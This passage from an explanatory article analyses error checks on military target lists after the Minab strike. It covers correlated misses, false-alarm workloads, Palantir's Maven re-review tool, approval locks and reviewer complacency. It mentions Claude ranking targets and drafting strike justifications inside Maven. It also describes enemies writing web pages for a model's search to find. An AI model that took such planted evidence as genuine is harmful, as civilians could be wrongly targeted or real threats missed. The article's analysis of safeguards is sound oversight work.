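both miss  =  (0.30 × 5%)  +  (0.70 × 5%)²
           =  1.5%         +  0.12%
           =  about 1.6%
```

Two checks then miss more than six times as many errors as the simple multiplication suggests.

| Share of misses from a common cause | Two checks miss | Three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

When 30 percent of misses have a common cause, adding a third check of the same sort barely helps. A second check that shares fewer causes with the first helps much more, as the 10 percent row shows. A new picture and a school register make a good pair because they come from different sources, but a wrong coordinate would make both fail, since the software would examine the wrong place each time.

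The 30 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has published the true share for target data. The share was close to 100 percent in the checks on the Belgrade embassy, because the databases contained copies of the same address. AI can recreate the problem within one system. Military Times reports that Claude, inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. If it based them on the label in the target record, even a well-argued justification would not have been independent evidence that the label was right.

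### Nine real errors among 58 alerts

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are wrong, and software detects 90 percent of errors but also flags 5 percent of correct entries.

| | Wrong entries | Correct entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 49 | about 58 |
| No alert | 1 | about 941 | about 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in six identifies a real error, because correct entries far outnumber wrong ones. Even so, at half an hour each, reviewing the 58 alerts takes 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. Wrong entries make up about 0.1 percent of the targets that pass the check, down from 1 percent of the original list.

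The result depends on how reviewers handle the alerts. If they dismiss a third of the correct ones as routine, three of the nine detected errors stay on the list, leaving four wrong targets instead of one.

If a more sensitive setting detected 99 percent of errors with a 30 percent false alarm rate, the software would usually catch all ten errors but raise about 300 alerts, or about 150 hours of work. Staff preparing a contingency plan months ahead have time to check these, but doing so is much harder in the last two days before an attack. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500. If each had a separate target and the first set of rates applied, 13 or 14 wrong targets would have passed without an alert.

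### Palantir's re-review tool

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function looks for factors that would disqualify a target and can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The person said it had already caught some anomalies.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, described what appears to be the same work in a CBS interview in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that he said the company had built additional AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". He said Bloomberg's account of excessive reliance on Maven was wrong and that he thought human error was the likely cause, but he advised people to wait for the final investigation.

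Neither account gives a figure, and "some anomalies" could refer to anything from misspelled place names to false labels. To judge the tool, outsiders would need to know how many targets it has examined, how many of its alerts were correct, and how often it catches known errors in tests.

The check also depends on which sources the tool reads. Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS, and has added more since. If those sources still exclude the school's website and the separate system where an analyst noted the changes at Minab, the tool would review the same old label again. It is not public whether the function runs on every target or only on request, or whether it can stop an approval.

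Palantir has a commercial reason to talk about the tool. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection as anticipating the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. This commercial interest is a reason to want an outside test of the company's claim. Palantir did not sign the White House pledge in which several AI developers promised to work with external auditors. Sankar said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that the pledge was for companies that make AI models, which Palantir does not, and that nobody had asked it to sign.

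There is little independent evidence on earlier military AI, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased and saw no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. The findings also may not apply to software that checks target data for errors, which is different from software that finds targets.

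### Warnings that commanders can override

CNN's sources said that commanders approved strikes on Iran despite alerts about old records. A software lock might have prevented those approvals, though better detection would not have. The lock would block approval of any fixed target with a stale record until an analyst had entered a new observation of the site, with its date, its source and the analyst's name.

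Checking 500 old records at half an hour each would take about 250 hours, or three working days for a dozen people. Commanders would reasonably want an exception for urgent threats, such as a launcher preparing to fire. The exception could require a senior officer's written reason and leave a permanent log. It would rarely apply to a barracks that has stood in the same place for 20 years.

Staff under pressure could still type "re-examined" without looking. The form can make this harder by requiring details that staff can get only from a new picture, such as how many entrances the building has and whether any open onto a public street. Another analyst could then check a random sample of the entries.

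Such a lock would have to go at the approval step, which may soon be the main task left to people. Rozouvan reports for Janes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's software can be automated until a human approves the target and the system connects sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet.

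No public US rule requires a lock of this kind. Hudson argues more broadly that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive already calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so the extension might bring similar tests to software that proposes targets, though testing alone would not oblige a commander to heed an alert.

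### Thin registers and planted signs

Registers are least complete in war zones, where schools move into houses, clinics open in basements, and the officials who kept the lists may have fled. Suppose that 1 percent of the buildings on a target list are actually schools or clinics. If the register covers 95 percent of such places, a building with no entry has about a 0.05 percent chance of being one. If it covers 40 percent, the chance is still about 0.6 percent.

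The software should report how complete a register is in the district being checked, and should not count a missing entry as a pass where coverage is poor. Aid organisations and displaced families' networks may have better information than any official list. Asking them has risks, since some hospitals in north-west Syria were bombed after giving their coordinates to the UN.

An enemy can exploit these checks by painting a playground beside a weapons store or adding a false school to a public map. If a model searches the web for objections, the enemy can write pages for it to find. A real school leaves traces over years, as the one in Minab did. A program can therefore give more weight to evidence that predates the conflict and comes from several unrelated places, and less to a map entry added last week.

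Planted signs also achieve less if an alert prompts a closer look instead of automatically cancelling the strike. Analysts can watch the supposed school on a weekday morning. Being fooled then mostly causes delay, which can be serious if the store holds missiles about to be fired. If doubt remains about a building normally used as a school or home, Article 52 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian, regardless of what the software does or whether the enemy has faked a few signs.

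### When a passed check replaces a person

An automated check may make people less careful, because they can take a green mark on the screen to mean that somebody has already checked the data. Central Command staff reportedly made this assumption about Maven before the Minab strike. CSIS is more favourable, arguing that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour because people can quickly validate the labels that AI proposes. But quick validation is rigorous only if the reviewer can compare the label with independent information.

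Sankar says AI helps staff carry out safety checks more consistently, and that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four. If staff spent a twentieth of the saved time checking the results, they would have about 200 hours, enough to examine 400 targets for half an hour each. Commanders decide whether staff get that time, and may prefer that they use it to produce more targets.

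Instead of a green mark, the display could show what the software compared and how old each source was, so that a reviewer can see what remains unknown. It might read, for example, "Last image 2019. No school register for this district."

Managers can also measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. At airports, software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could do the same with invented targets whose files contain a known error, such as a clinic with an old military label. To keep these targets off any list used for strikes, staff would need to hold them in a separate training queue or remove them before approval, and a second person would have to confirm that none remained.
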